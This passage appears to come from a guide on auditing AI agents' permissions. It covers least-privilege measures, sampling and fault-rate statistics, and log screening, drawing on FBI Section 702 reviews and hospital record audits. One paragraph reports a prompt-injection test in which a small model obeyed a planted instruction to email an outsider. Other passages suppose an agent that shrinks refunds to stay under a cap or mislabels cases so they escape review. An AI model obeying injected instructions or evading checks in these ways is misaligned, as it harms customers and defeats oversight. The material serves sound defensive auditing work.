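Of the 6 units in total, three come from permissions granted before the agent needs them, such as the ability to send messages while it is still reading. The other three come from permissions kept too long, such as the ability to read after the reading is done. Granting each permission when the agent first needs it removes the early units, but removing the late ones requires automatic expiry. Yu and colleagues therefore report late exposure separately and use the term "privilege creep" only for that.

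They then replayed 12 short workflows involving storage, communication and cloud operations, and added a fourth way of granting permissions, full access, in which the agent holds every permission in its field throughout. The average totals were 117.33 for full access, 26 when the task's permissions were granted at the start, 13 when each was granted at first need, and 0 when each was granted only for its own step. Late exposure was 13 under all three arrangements that let the agent keep its permissions. Of the 117.33 under full access, 91.33 came from permissions that the task never needed.

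These numbers are very weak evidence about real agents, because the researchers wrote the workflows and defined the required permissions themselves, and no AI model took part in the replay. Every workflow had between four and seven steps, with one new permission at each. For any such task of n steps, granting all the task's permissions at the start must give n(n − 1), and granting each one when it is first needed must give half that. Equal numbers of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps therefore give averages of exactly 26 and 13. The zero was also guaranteed, because the software received the list of what each step needed. The full-access figure depends on how many unnecessary permissions the researchers made available. The replay does confirm that the software calculates the measure correctly, which was its main purpose.

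In a small separate test that did involve a model, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2 7B, a small language model, an email task and planted an instruction to send a second message to an outsider after the legitimate one. The model tried to obey in all 12 runs that contained the instruction. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent had kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The test used one task and one planted instruction, and the repeated runs all followed the same course, so the result is better treated as a demonstration than as an estimate of how often expiry helps.

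Suppose the refund agent handles each refund in four steps (reading the request, checking the delivery, paying and telling the customer) and needs one permission for each step. With 60 permissions always available, 59 are unneeded at every step, or 236 over the whole refund. If the shop removed the 51 idle permissions, 8 would be unneeded at each step, or 32 over the whole refund. The shop could reduce that total further only by granting permissions for shorter periods.

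To calculate this from real records, the auditor needs to know when each permission began and ended and when the agent used it. Somebody also has to decide what each step needed, which is harder for an agent that plans its own steps than for a fixed workflow. Totals grow with the length of the task, so an agent that retries a failed payment five times will score worse than one that succeeds immediately. Comparing the average per step avoids much of this problem.

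### Where the large figures come from

Security writing often cites alarming figures about unused permissions. As recently as October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues repeated two of the best-known claims, that cloud identities use only 1% of their permissions and that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows have more than they need. Both figures have a real source, but they are less reliable than they seem.

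They cite a Microsoft blog post (2023) for the 1% figure, which comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). An identity here is any account, human or software, that can act in the cloud. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations' cloud systems. It does not explain how it calculated the 1%, which could be an average across identities or the used share of all permissions combined. The report also advertises Entra Permissions Management and invites readers to request a trial.

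Other numbers in the report help explain why the figure is so low. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. If the 1% is an average across identities, these count as zeros, and the remaining 40% or so used about 2.5% of their permissions on average. More than half of identities were also "super admins" with access to everything. A super admin with 10,000 permissions would have to use 100 different ones in a quarter to reach 1%. The share can fall even when nobody's behaviour changes, because providers add permissions whenever they launch a service.

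Other measurements vary considerably. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* found that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used, though the figure may refer to distinct kinds of permission rather than each identity's share. Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use* cites a 2022 figure from Permiso, another security company, of 5.3% across users and roles. The sources agree that most cloud permissions go unused, but they don't support a figure as precise as 1%, and the apparent doubling from 1% to 2% isn't evidence of improvement.

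*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A workflow is a set of automated tasks, such as testing a program whenever somebody changes it. At the time, every workflow could change the code in its repository by default. Developers could narrow this access by adding a "permissions" field to the workflow's file, but only about 900 workflows (0.2%) had one, and the other 99.8% did not.

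Koishybayev and colleagues counted how many developers had not changed a default setting. They did not compare what each workflow was allowed to do with what it did or needed to do. Some workflows have to write to the repository, and the sample probably contains more of these than usual, because the researchers found repositories by looking for activity that workflows had generated in them.

An accurate version of the paper's claim is that in mid-2021, 99.8% of the sampled workflows did not use the setting that could have narrowed their access. Nobody measured how many had permissions they did not need. That share may well have been high, because the default was very broad. A workflow that only posted comments could also rewrite the code, and the researchers argue that most automated testing and publishing does not need that access. The data goes up to July 2021, so the figure should not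 be used to describe GitHub today.

The newest large figure comes from a 2026 study by Oso and the data security company Cyera. They studied 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, and reported that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. Cyera calls this the first empirical study of how companies' permissions are used, although Microsoft had been publishing figures for cloud infrastructure since 2021.

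Most of the 96% seems to come from people who never open the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. The 96% is mainly evidence of forgotten accounts, which call for a different remedy from roles that are too broad. For a system that works every day, such as the refund agent, the better comparison is the 83% of permissions that active workers left unused.

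The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 4% of workers are active and use 17% of their permissions, and all workers hold about the same number, total use should be about 0.7%, not 4%. Neither company shows the calculation, but the 4% total could still be right if active workers hold about a quarter of all permissions, or if a few busy applications raise the total.

Both companies sell products that address the problem they measured. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* says its purpose was to show customers how many excess permissions they had so that Oso could help reduce them. Oso also acknowledges that its sample consists of companies that already invest in managing access, which may have fewer excess permissions than average. None of this makes the count wrong, but Cyera goes too far when it writes that "access that no one exercises can be revoked without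 anyone noticing". Ninety days of data can't establish that, because a permission used only to prepare a tax summary each January could go unused for the whole period, and the accountant who needs the summary would notice if it were revoked.

Both publications' warnings about AI agents are also predictions. The study measured human workers, and Oso labels its comparison with an agent illustrative. An agent that inherits an employee's idle permissions is a reasonable concern, but the 96% figure does not show how many of them the agent would use.

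### Rules on periodic reviews

Some organisations must review permissions whether or not they measure use. Under requirement 7.2.5.1 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), mandatory since 31 March 2025, businesses that handle payment card data must periodically review the access of application and system accounts, which automated systems use. They must confirm that the access still suits each account's function and correct any that does not, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate.

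The business decides how often to review automated systems' accounts, based on a documented risk analysis, while the standard requires a review of people's accounts at least every six months. The requirement for automated systems would cover the refund agent's account if the agent can reach card data, which depends on how much of the payment process the shop has left to its payment company.

Under control AC-6(7) of NIST SP 800-53, an organisation decides how often to check that users still need their privileges, and which roles or classes of users to include. If it lists only staff roles, it may never review its automated systems.

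Neither rule requires measuring the share of permissions that go unused, so a manager could read a list of the refund agent's 60 permissions, decide they all sound plausible for customer service, and sign. Usage figures make that harder, because the manager has to explain why the agent needs a permission it has not used for a year.

AWS recommends going through automated findings every week and holding formal reviews at intervals that depend on the risk. It lists reviewing only once a year or after an incident, and giving every agent the same schedule, as common mistakes. The shop might therefore review the refund agent every quarter, because it moves money, and the stock script once a year. It should also set an alert for any change to either system's permissions, since somebody could give the stock script access to the bank account the day after its review. For each idle permission it keeps,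 the shop should record the job or emergency that justifies it and who vouched for it, so that the next reviewer can check whether the reason still holds.

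## Reviewing individual uses, in full or by sample

Removing idle permissions doesn't address misuse of the rest. To find out how often the refund agent makes payments it shouldn't, somebody has to judge whether individual refunds were within the limits.

### Judging a single use

Suppose the agent refunded $62 for a kettle on 4 May. After software checks simple limits, such as the $100 cap, a reviewer has to judge the purpose of the refund. In the log, the agent gave a defect as the reason and cited a message from the customer. The reviewer reads the message to confirm that the customer complained that the kettle doesn't heat, then uses the shop's written rule to decide whether that is enough evidence.

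She marks each refund as within the limits, outside them, or "can't tell". If it was outside, she also records which limit the agent broke and the likely cause. The shop should decide in advance how to count refunds to customers who lie. If the customer invented the defect and the agent followed the evidence rule, it makes sense to count the refund as compliant and record the loss separately, as a sign that the rule is too loose.

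Reviews of the FBI's searches of intercepted messages are a well-documented example. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages to and from Americans, and FBI staff may search, or "query", the part of the collection they receive. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under the court's existing authorisation, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The reviews are useful for their methods, but their fault rates can't be carried over to automated systems because people ran the queries, some of them with batch tools that search for many terms at once.

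The rules appear in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the watchdog of the Department of Justice (DOJ). Every query has to pass a three-part test known as the query standard:

- Purpose: the person must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence information.
- Justification: the person must have specific facts that make the query reasonably likely to retrieve such information.
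- Design: the search term must be tailored to retrieve that information without unnecessarily bringing in anything else.

A typing error can make a query fail this standard. If an analyst has good reason to search for a suspect's phone number but gets one digit wrong, the query is unjustified because nothing connects the number she searched for to the suspect.

The same test fits refunds quite well. The agent must be trying to compensate the customer for a permitted reason, and it must have evidence of the defect. If a customer ordered a kettle and a toaster and only the kettle is defective, the agent should refund only the kettle.

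The FBI's internal auditors use a checklist for each query. They check whether an authorised person approved it, whether the search terms match the approved ones, whether the user applied any agreed restrictions, whether the query passes the three-part test, and what the user did with the results. If something is missing, they email the user, copy in a lawyer, and record the reply next to their own assessment. This works less well when the user wrote no reason at the time, because reviewers may ask months later and the user may not remember why she ran the search.

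### When two reviewers disagree

Two careful people will sometimes judge the same refund differently. To measure this, the shop can have two reviewers judge the same refunds separately, with neither seeing the other's answers. Suppose they do this for 300 refunds, with these results:

| | Second reviewer: within limits | Second reviewer: outside limits |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: within limits | 285 | 4 |
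| First reviewer: outside limits | 6 | 5 |

They agreed on 290 of the 300, or 96.7%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each passed nearly everything without looking would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.967. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same pass rate but passed or faulted refunds at random. The first reviewer passed 289 refunds and the second passed 291, so Pₑ = (289/300 × 291/300) + (11/300 × 9/300) = 0.936. Kappa is therefore about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The shop may find a simpler count more useful, which is that both reviewers faulted only 5 of the 15 refunds faulted by at least one of them.

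The fault rate is 1.7% (5 in 300) if none of the ten disputed refunds is a fault, and 5% (15 in 300) if all of them are.

To settle their disagreements, the reviewers should first compare notes, since one may have missed a message. The manager who granted the permission can decide the rest. Suppose eight of the ten disagreements depend on whether a customer's word is enough without a photograph, and the manager decides that it is. This clarifies the rule, so the reviewers should apply it to all 300 refunds and write it down for the next audit. If she finds one fault in the other two disputes, and the new rule changes no other answers, the final count of faults is six.

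The FBI's reviews had a similar problem with the rule itself. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the FBI and the DOJ's National Security Division, whose lawyers review the queries, had no common understanding of "reasonably likely". In 2021 the court called the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient". Later that year the FBI and the division worked with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on written guidance that included examples of proper and improper queries. Such examples are probably the easiest way to reduce disagreement, because reviewers can compare a new case with a settled one.

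Reviewers' judgement can also change from one audit to the next. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of queries in their first sample met the standard, and 96% in their second. National Security Division staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the auditors had become better at applying the standard between the two audits, so some of the increase may have come from the auditors rather than the people running the queries. An organisation can test for this by slipping a few cases from the old audit into the new one and checking whether reviewers give the same answers.

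Since April 2024, the FBI's internal auditors and the National Security Division have both reviewed every query that the FBI labels as concerning an American. This could have produced thousands of pairs of judgements, but nobody has published how often the two teams agreed. The Inspector General's office decided that a direct comparison was impractical because the teams were checking against different rules, each could influence the other's findings, and the auditors kept updating the spreadsheet that held their results. An organisation can measure agreement only if it saves each reviewer's first answer before anyone discusses it.

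### When to review everything

The shop can check every refund against some limits and only a sample against others. It has no reason to sample for limits that software can check. But if a person spent ten minutes judging the purpose of each refund, reviewing all 40,000 would take 6,667 hours, the work of nearly 13 full-time employees for the quarter. Reviewing a sample of 300 would take 50 hours.

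Full review is worthwhile when a single fault could do serious harm or when there are few uses to check. If the agent could also close customers' accounts and did so 70 times in the quarter, the shop should review all 70. A sample is enough when the shop wants to know how common a fault is and can tolerate missing individual cases.

The National Security Division reviews some kinds of query in full and samples the rest. It reviews every query labelled as concerning an American, as a 2024 law required, along with every batch of queries and every query on sensitive subjects such as politicians, journalists and religious organisations. The Inspector General's office recommended that the FBI's short-staffed internal auditors stop duplicating the full review and either review something else or use samples themselves.

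### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every refund has the same chance of being selected. The auditor finalizes the list of refunds, numbers them from 1 to 40,000, and has software pick 300 numbers at random. She should keep the list and the program's starting value (its "seed") so that somebody else can reproduce the selection. A sample of just the first 300 refunds of the quarter would miss a fault that began in the second month.

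She should also fix the sample size in advance, since an auditor who stops whenever the results look good tends to report good results. If the evidence for a selected refund has disappeared, she should keep the refund in the sample and mark it "can't tell". Replacing it with one that has better records would hide the cases where the agent may have acted without evidence.

A simple random sample may contain too few of the refunds that matter most. If 4,000 of the 40,000 refunds were for more than $50, a sample of 300 would include about 30 of them, which is too few to say much about them. The auditor can instead divide the refunds into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. The table shows possible results from 150 refunds in each group.

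| Amount | Refunds in the quarter | Sampled | Faults found | Estimated faults in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or less | 36,000 | 150 | 2 | 480 |
| More than $50 | 4,000 | 150 | 12 | 320 |
| Total | 40,000 | 300 | 14 | 800 |

The estimated fault rate is 800 in 40,000, or 2%. Dividing the sample's 14 faults by its 300 refunds would give 4.7%, which is wrong because large refunds make up a far greater share of the sample than of the quarter's refunds. The auditor has to scale up the fault count for each group separately before adding them.

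In this example, the stratified sample estimates the overall error rate slightly less precisely than a simple random sample of the same size would, because only 150 refunds represent the 36,000 small ones. In return, the shop learns that the agent gets about 8% of large refunds wrong.

### Stating the uncertainty

If the auditor draws a simple random sample of 300 refunds and finds no faults, the shop can't conclude that there were none among the 40,000. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that all 300 are fine is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a fault rate of 0.5%, this chance is 22%, so a clean sample would not be surprising. For a rate of 1%, it is about 5%. Auditors usually use 5% as the cutoff, so they would report with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, which still allows up to 400 bad refunds in the quarter.

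A convenient shortcut, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the sample size. It works only when the sample contains no faults.

| Sample size, no faults found | Highest plausible fault rate | Bad refunds among 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |

The total number of refunds hardly affects the upper limit on the rate of bad ones. If a sample of 300 from four million refunds contained no bad ones, the limit would also be about 1%, although 1% of four million is 40,000 bad refunds.

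After the manager settled the disputes, the sample contained six faults. The best estimate of the fault rate is therefore 6/300, or 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample of 300 would contain six or more faults only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, six or fewer would be equally rare. If the auditor repeated the sampling many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For the quarter's 40,000 refunds, the interval corresponds to about 300 to 1,700 bad refunds.

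Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. The formula in many introductory textbooks, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is easier but unreliable when faults are rare. For six faults it gives 0.4% to 3.6%. For none it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean that finding no faults in a sample proves there are none among the uses that weren't sampled.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. If reviewers also answered "can't tell" for 12 of the 300 refunds, the fault rate in the sample itself could be anywhere from 2% to 6%, depending on how many of those 12 were faults. The auditor should report the 12 alongside the interval, because a larger sample would not resolve them.

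### What reviewers found in the FBI's queries

From 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025, the National Security Division carried out all three kinds of review in the table. The Inspector General's office relied on the division's findings and did not recheck individual queries. A "U.S.-person query" uses a search term likely to identify an American person or company.

| Queries reviewed | How reviewers chose them | Faults | Fault rate |
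|---|---|---|---|
| 9,089 labelled as U.S.-person queries | All of them | 127 | 1.4% |
| 498 labelled as other queries | Random sample from across the FBI, May and June 2024 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 10,667 labelled as other queries | Reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 149 | 1.4% |

Of the 127 faulty U.S.-person queries, 68 broke the query standard. Typing errors caused 37 of these. Another 13 were too broad, usually because the user had forgotten to apply a restriction that a lawyer had approved. In the other 18, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. Since April 2024, FBI staff have needed approval before running a U.S.-person query, which helps explain why most of these faults were mistakes in carrying out a search rather than bad decisions to search.

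Other queries met the standard but broke a procedural rule. In 49 cases the user had not obtained a lawyer's approval, and in three the written reason was inadequate. Reviewers also found nine sensitive queries without the necessary approval. The published figures do not show how far these groups overlap, so the counts need not add up to 127.

The compliance rate depends on which of these faults count. It is 98.6% if all of them count, 99.3% if only failures to meet the query standard count, and 99.8% if only the 18 unjustified searches count. An auditor should publish the breakdown, because a reader worried about privacy will want a different figure from a manager worried about paperwork.

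Official sources also differ slightly on the overall rate. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), gives 98.66% for the same year and cites the Inspector General's report, but 127 faults in 9,089 queries is 98.60%. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives 98.9%. Sampling error can't explain these differences if reviewers looked at every labelled query. An audit report should therefore give the numbers of faults and queries and the dates as well as the percentage.

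The reviewers found four faults in the sample of 498 queries, a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.0%, assuming that they drew the queries individually at random. Two of the four were U.S.-person queries with the wrong label, and one was a typing error. In the fourth, a user had searched for spam to mark it as uninteresting, which is not a search for foreign intelligence. The court approved an exception for such searches in September 2024, but the reviewers rightly applied the rule in force at the time.

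The field-office figure is based on over twenty times as many queries, but it is a less reliable estimate for the FBI as a whole. The division chose offices according to a schedule, with the largest due for review every other year, and examined 60 to 90 days of queries at each. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warns that results from selected offices do not necessarily represent the whole FBI. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for leaving some offices out.

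Three FBI field offices also reported four of their own faulty U.S.-person queries to the National Security Division over the year, three with typing errors and one without a lawyer's approval. Reviewers found 127, so self-reports made up about 3% of the known faults. This low share is not evidence that staff were hiding things, because someone who mistypes a number may never notice, and someone who does notice may assume that the weekly review will catch it. But an organisation that relied on self-reports would have believed that its staff made only four mistakes that year.

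### What counts as one use

A fault rate can depend more on the unit of review than on the number of faults. For example, an FBI analyst might search for 50 phone numbers from a suspect's contact list in one batch query. Each number has to meet the query standard. If two fail, reviewers treat all 50 queries as faulty, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

Suppose an office ran this batch and 950 single queries, all of which were fine. The same records then give three different fault rates:

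| What counts as one use | Faults | Uses | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each search term | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Each search term, but one bad term spoils its whole batch | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Each time somebody runs a search | 1 | 951 | 0.1% |

Counting search terms is best for estimating how many people's messages the FBI searched without good reason, while counting searches is better for judging how often staff make bad decisions. Treating the whole batch as faulty is harsh, but it gives staff a reason to check every number. Problems arise when an auditor changes the unit of counting between audits, or compares two organisations that use different units.

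Repeated searches also affect the fault rate. The 9,089 queries include repeats, while the government's public statistics count each distinct search term once. An analyst who runs the same justified search every morning adds a compliant query to the total each day, which lowers the fault rate even if no one has become more careful.

Faults also tend to cluster. Reviewers found 149 faults in the field-office reviews, and one user who searched for spam caused 43 of them. Another 64 were U.S.-person queries with the wrong label. Reviewers found two more mislabelled queries of this kind in the FBI-wide sample, for a total of 66, and 37 of those came from one user who relied on outdated guidance. At least 35 of that user's errors must be among the 149, so one or two people caused at least 78 of the 149 faults, more than half.

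This makes the usual interval misleading. If the 10,667 queries were independent, the fault rate of 1.4% would have an interval of roughly 1.2% to 1.6%. But without the 43 spam searches the rate would have been 1.0%, well outside that range. The reviews happened to include one person's office, and that changed the rate by more than the interval allows for.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that the FBI's overall fault rate between December 2023 and May 2024 was 5.29%, largely because one analyst had misunderstood the rules. Without that analyst's errors, the rate would have been 1.61%. ODNI also attributes earlier swings in the rate partly to large faulty batches and to the pandemic's effect on the number of reviews.

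An AI agent's faults can cluster too, since it may apply the same misreading to every case in a session. Suppose the refund agent works in 400 sessions of 100 refunds each, and in eight of those sessions it misreads the policy and gets every refund wrong. The overall fault rate is 2%. An auditor who picks 300 individual refunds at random has about a 0.2% chance of finding no faults. An auditor who picks three sessions at random and reads every refund in them also reviews 300 refunds, but has a 94% chance of finding no faults.

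Reading whole sessions lets the reviewer see how the agent reached its decisions. But the auditor should then treat the session as the unit when calculating the interval, and three sessions are far too few. Even when she samples individual refunds, she should record which session each fault came from. This helps her tell whether forty faults share one cause, and may need only one correction, or are unrelated, which would suggest that the agent is unreliable in general.

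### Uses that escape the review

The full review of U.S.-person queries covered only those that FBI staff had labelled as such. A U.S.-person query with the wrong label is left out of that review, and the software does not prompt for a lawyer's approval. Of the 64 mislabelled queries in the field-office reviews, 57 had no such approval.

Most wrong labels were probably mistakes, but staff also have a reason to mislabel U.S.-person queries deliberately, because they must write a justification if they use the correct label. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes an employee who did this to see a query's results without writing one, although the query met the standard. The FBI later changed its software to require the justification before the search, but users can still avoid it by choosing the wrong label.

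The 66 mislabelled queries were about 0.6% of those that reviewers examined under the non-U.S.-person label. The share is small, but the FBI runs many such queries and the reviewers examined only some of them. These figures don't show how many U.S.-person queries the full review missed, so the 98.6% compliance rate applies only to queries that staff labelled as U.S.-person, correctly or not.

The refund agent could cause the same problem if the shop reviews every refund that the agent marks as "unusual" and none of the rest, because the agent's own labels would then determine what gets checked. The auditor should therefore always take a random sample of the refunds not marked as unusual, and check the labels as well as the payments. She can also use information that the agent does not control, such as the courier's records, which might show that a customer received a parcel the agent marked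 as undelivered.

Some searches had no label because nobody had thought of them as queries. Since 2014, an FBI system had let users narrow their search results to one participant's messages. In August 2024 the National Security Division began to question this filter, and in early 2025 it decided that each use was a new query. The system had kept no record of these uses, so reviewers could not check them. The division thought most uses would have met the query standard, because the filter usually showed only part of what the original search had already found. But if the participant was an American, the user had probably skipped the required approval and written reason.

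The FBI switched the filter off, changed it to record each use as a query, and switched it on again later in 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled in March 2026 on search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records. The government has not released the ruling and is reportedly appealing, so the number of searches is unknown. Without records, those searches could not have appeared in a sample of the query logs, however large.

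## Searching the whole log for suspect uses

If the refund agent made ten terrible refunds among its 40,000, a random sample of 300 would have about a 93% chance of missing all of them. To find rare faults, the auditor can screen the log, which means having software test every refund and flag the suspicious ones for a person to read.

### Six tests for every use

The simplest test checks whether a refund directly breached a limit by exceeding $100, going to a different card from the one that paid, or falling outside the permission's dates. The payment system should already block most of these refunds, but somebody may have changed its settings. The test has to apply the cap in force on the day of each refund.

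Next, the software looks for one transaction split into several. Suppose the log contains these three refunds:

| Time | Order | Refund | Under $100? | Total for the order so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 5512 | $90 | Yes | $90 |
| 10:40 | 5513 | $35 | Yes | $35 |
| 16:15 | 5512 | $90 | Yes | $180 |

Each refund passes individually, but the total for order 5512 is $80 over the limit. The total should cover the order's whole history, because its refunds may fall in different quarters. The auditor can also add up refunds by customer, in case the agent spread one large refund over two orders. A high total for a customer is only a reason to look further, since someone who shops every week will have more returns.

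A cap can also make refunds bunch just below it. If a $140 toaster arrives broken, the agent should pass the case to a clerk, but it might refund $99 and close the request. To test for this, the auditor counts the refunds in each $5 band. If there are 200 between $85 and $90, 190 between $90 and $95, and 640 between $95 and $100, the agent may be reducing refunds to stay under the cap. The shop may also just sell a popular coffee machine for $99, so the auditor should compare each refund with the price of the goods.

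The agent averages about 440 refunds a day, so 1,300 on one Tuesday would also be worth checking, though a faulty batch of kettles could explain them. For hospital record systems, *From Simulation to Healthcare* describes software that learns the normal volume of requests and raises an alert when somebody makes many in a short time. A test like this can miss gradual growth. At 3% a week, refunds would double in about 24 weeks without any single week standing out, so the auditor should also compare current volume with a fixed period, such as the first month of the permission.

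Another test flags an agent's first use of a resource. It would catch a mistaken export of the customer list, for example, even though the agent had permission to make it. The test needs some weeks of history, because at the start every use is new. Since it flags only the first use, the reviewer has to check for later ones.

Finally, the software looks for use of the permission after the task ended. This requires an end date from another source, such as the time a clerk closed the customer's request. A refund three weeks later would be suspect. Hospitals can use discharge dates in the same way. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) includes the number of days since discharge in a simulation of record access. Some late use is legitimate, since billing staff may need a record after the patient has gone home.

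These tests are unlikely to catch a single $40 refund for a working kettle, because it looks like hundreds of proper refunds the agent makes every day.

### How many flags are right

Suppose 1% of the 40,000 refunds are improper, and the tests together catch 80% of them and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. The tests then flag 320 of the 400 improper refunds and 792 of the 39,600 proper ones. About 29% of the 1,112 flagged refunds are therefore improper.

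An error rate of 2% sounds low, but there are 99 proper refunds for every improper one, so most flags still fall on proper refunds. The same tests would look much better or worse if improper refunds were more or less common:

| Improper refunds | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Improper refunds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (0.1%) | 32 | 799 | 4% | 8 |
| 400 (1%) | 320 | 792 | 29% | 80 |
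| 2,000 (5%) | 1,600 | 760 | 68% | 400 |

Published results can look better than an organisation should expect. Hoang simulated 500 sessions in which hospitals and clinics opened shared patient records, and planted 99 anomalies among them. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of their flags were right. But a fifth of the sessions were anomalous, far more than a hospital should expect. The rules wrongly flagged about 17 of the 401 normal sessions, or 4.4%. At that rate, if only 1% of sessions had been anomalous, about 19% of the flags would have been right. The perfect detection rate also deserves little weight, because the anomalies were artificial.

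More sophisticated detectors have the same problem. In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to learn normal access to patient records and flag departures from it. They report an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it also depends on how common anomalies are. They used synthetic logs and acknowledge that tests on real ones are rare.

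Adding tests can increase the number of false flags. If each of six tests wrongly flagged 2% of proper refunds, independently of the others, together they would flag about 11%, or 4,500 refunds. The order-total test should produce almost no false flags, but nearly all the flags from the first-use test may be false. It makes sense to record how often each test's flags are right, and to tighten or drop the least accurate tests.

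At ten minutes each, reading all 1,112 flags would take 185 hours. An auditor with less time has to choose, which is the problem in *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018). Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, write the constraint like this:

θ₁V₁d₁ + θ₂V₂d₂ + … ≤ B

For each type of alert, θ is the chance that the auditor reviews any one alert, V is the time one review takes, and d is the number of alerts. B is the total time available. If the shop has 60 hours and each review takes 10 minutes, it can review 360 alerts. It might review all 112 alerts for exceeded order totals and a random 248 of the 1,000 less certain ones.

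Both papers treat auditing as a game against somebody who learns how the auditor works and then chooses what to attempt. The shop therefore has a good reason to give every type of flag some chance of review. If reviewers never read flags on refunds below $50, customers who make false claims may learn to keep their claims below that amount.

The tests also miss 80 improper refunds among the 38,888 they don't flag. A random sample of 300 unflagged refunds has about a 54% chance of containing none of the 80, since (1 − 80/38,888)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the tests caught everything. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read about 1,430 of them, which would take 238 hours.

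### Screening hospital records

Hospitals tend to give staff broad access to patients' records, because a nurse who can't open a record in an emergency may be unable to treat the patient safely. Many have therefore long relied on screening to find snooping afterwards. In the studies described here, people rather than automated systems opened the records, so the fault rates need the same caution as the FBI's.

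Yan and colleagues used logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center covering 56 working days in 2017. The logs contained about 10.75 million accesses, counting each pair of employee and patient once a day. Vanderbilt's rules raised an alert if the employee and patient shared a last name, a home address or a department, or lived within half a mile of each other. The rules produced more than 26,000 alerts, or about 460 a day. Around 197 of the daily alerts were based only on a shared last name.

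Yan and colleagues say that the vast majority of alerts are false, which is plausible, but they don't report a measurement. Their experiments assumed that an auditor could read 30, 50 or 70 alerts a day. Even at 70, about 85% would go unread. The rules would also miss an employee who looked up a celebrity or a former partner who lived across town.

In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) instead had software search the hospital's other data for a legitimate reason for each access. For example, if the appointments table shows that Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record. More generally, an explanation is a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee. A person then needs to examine only the accesses that have no such chain.

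They tested this on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, which recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. The basic explanations were that the employee had an appointment or visit with the patient, had written a document about the patient, or had opened the record before. Together these explained 90% of accesses.

Most of the explained accesses were repeats. Appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of the accesses in which an employee opened a patient's record for the first time that week, mainly because the hospital books appointments under the doctor's name and not the nurse's. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the first six days of the log to find groups of staff who opened the same patients' records. An appointment with one member of a group then counted as a reason for the others to open that patient's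 record. On the seventh day, this raised the share of all accesses explained to over 94%. With laboratory, medication and radiology data as well, the software explained 73% of first accesses.

Broader explanations can also make improper accesses look legitimate. To measure this, the researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired staff and patients at random. With one way of grouping staff, about 93% of the explained accesses were real when the software used only appointments, visits and documents. Adding the other data reduced this to 66%. If the software explained every access, the figure would be 50%. Real snooping is probably harder to detect than random pairs, because people look up colleagues and relatives, who may be connected to them in the data.

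Treating an earlier access as an explanation for a later one is especially risky. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 employees whom a medical centre's monitoring system had flagged over seven months in 2018 for accesses that all turned out to be breaches. Among employees who received no warning, 313 of 326 repeat breaches involved the same patient as the first. Under Fabbri and LeFevre's rule, an employee's first breach would have explained each of these 313. An auditor should accept a repeat access only if the first one had its own explanation.

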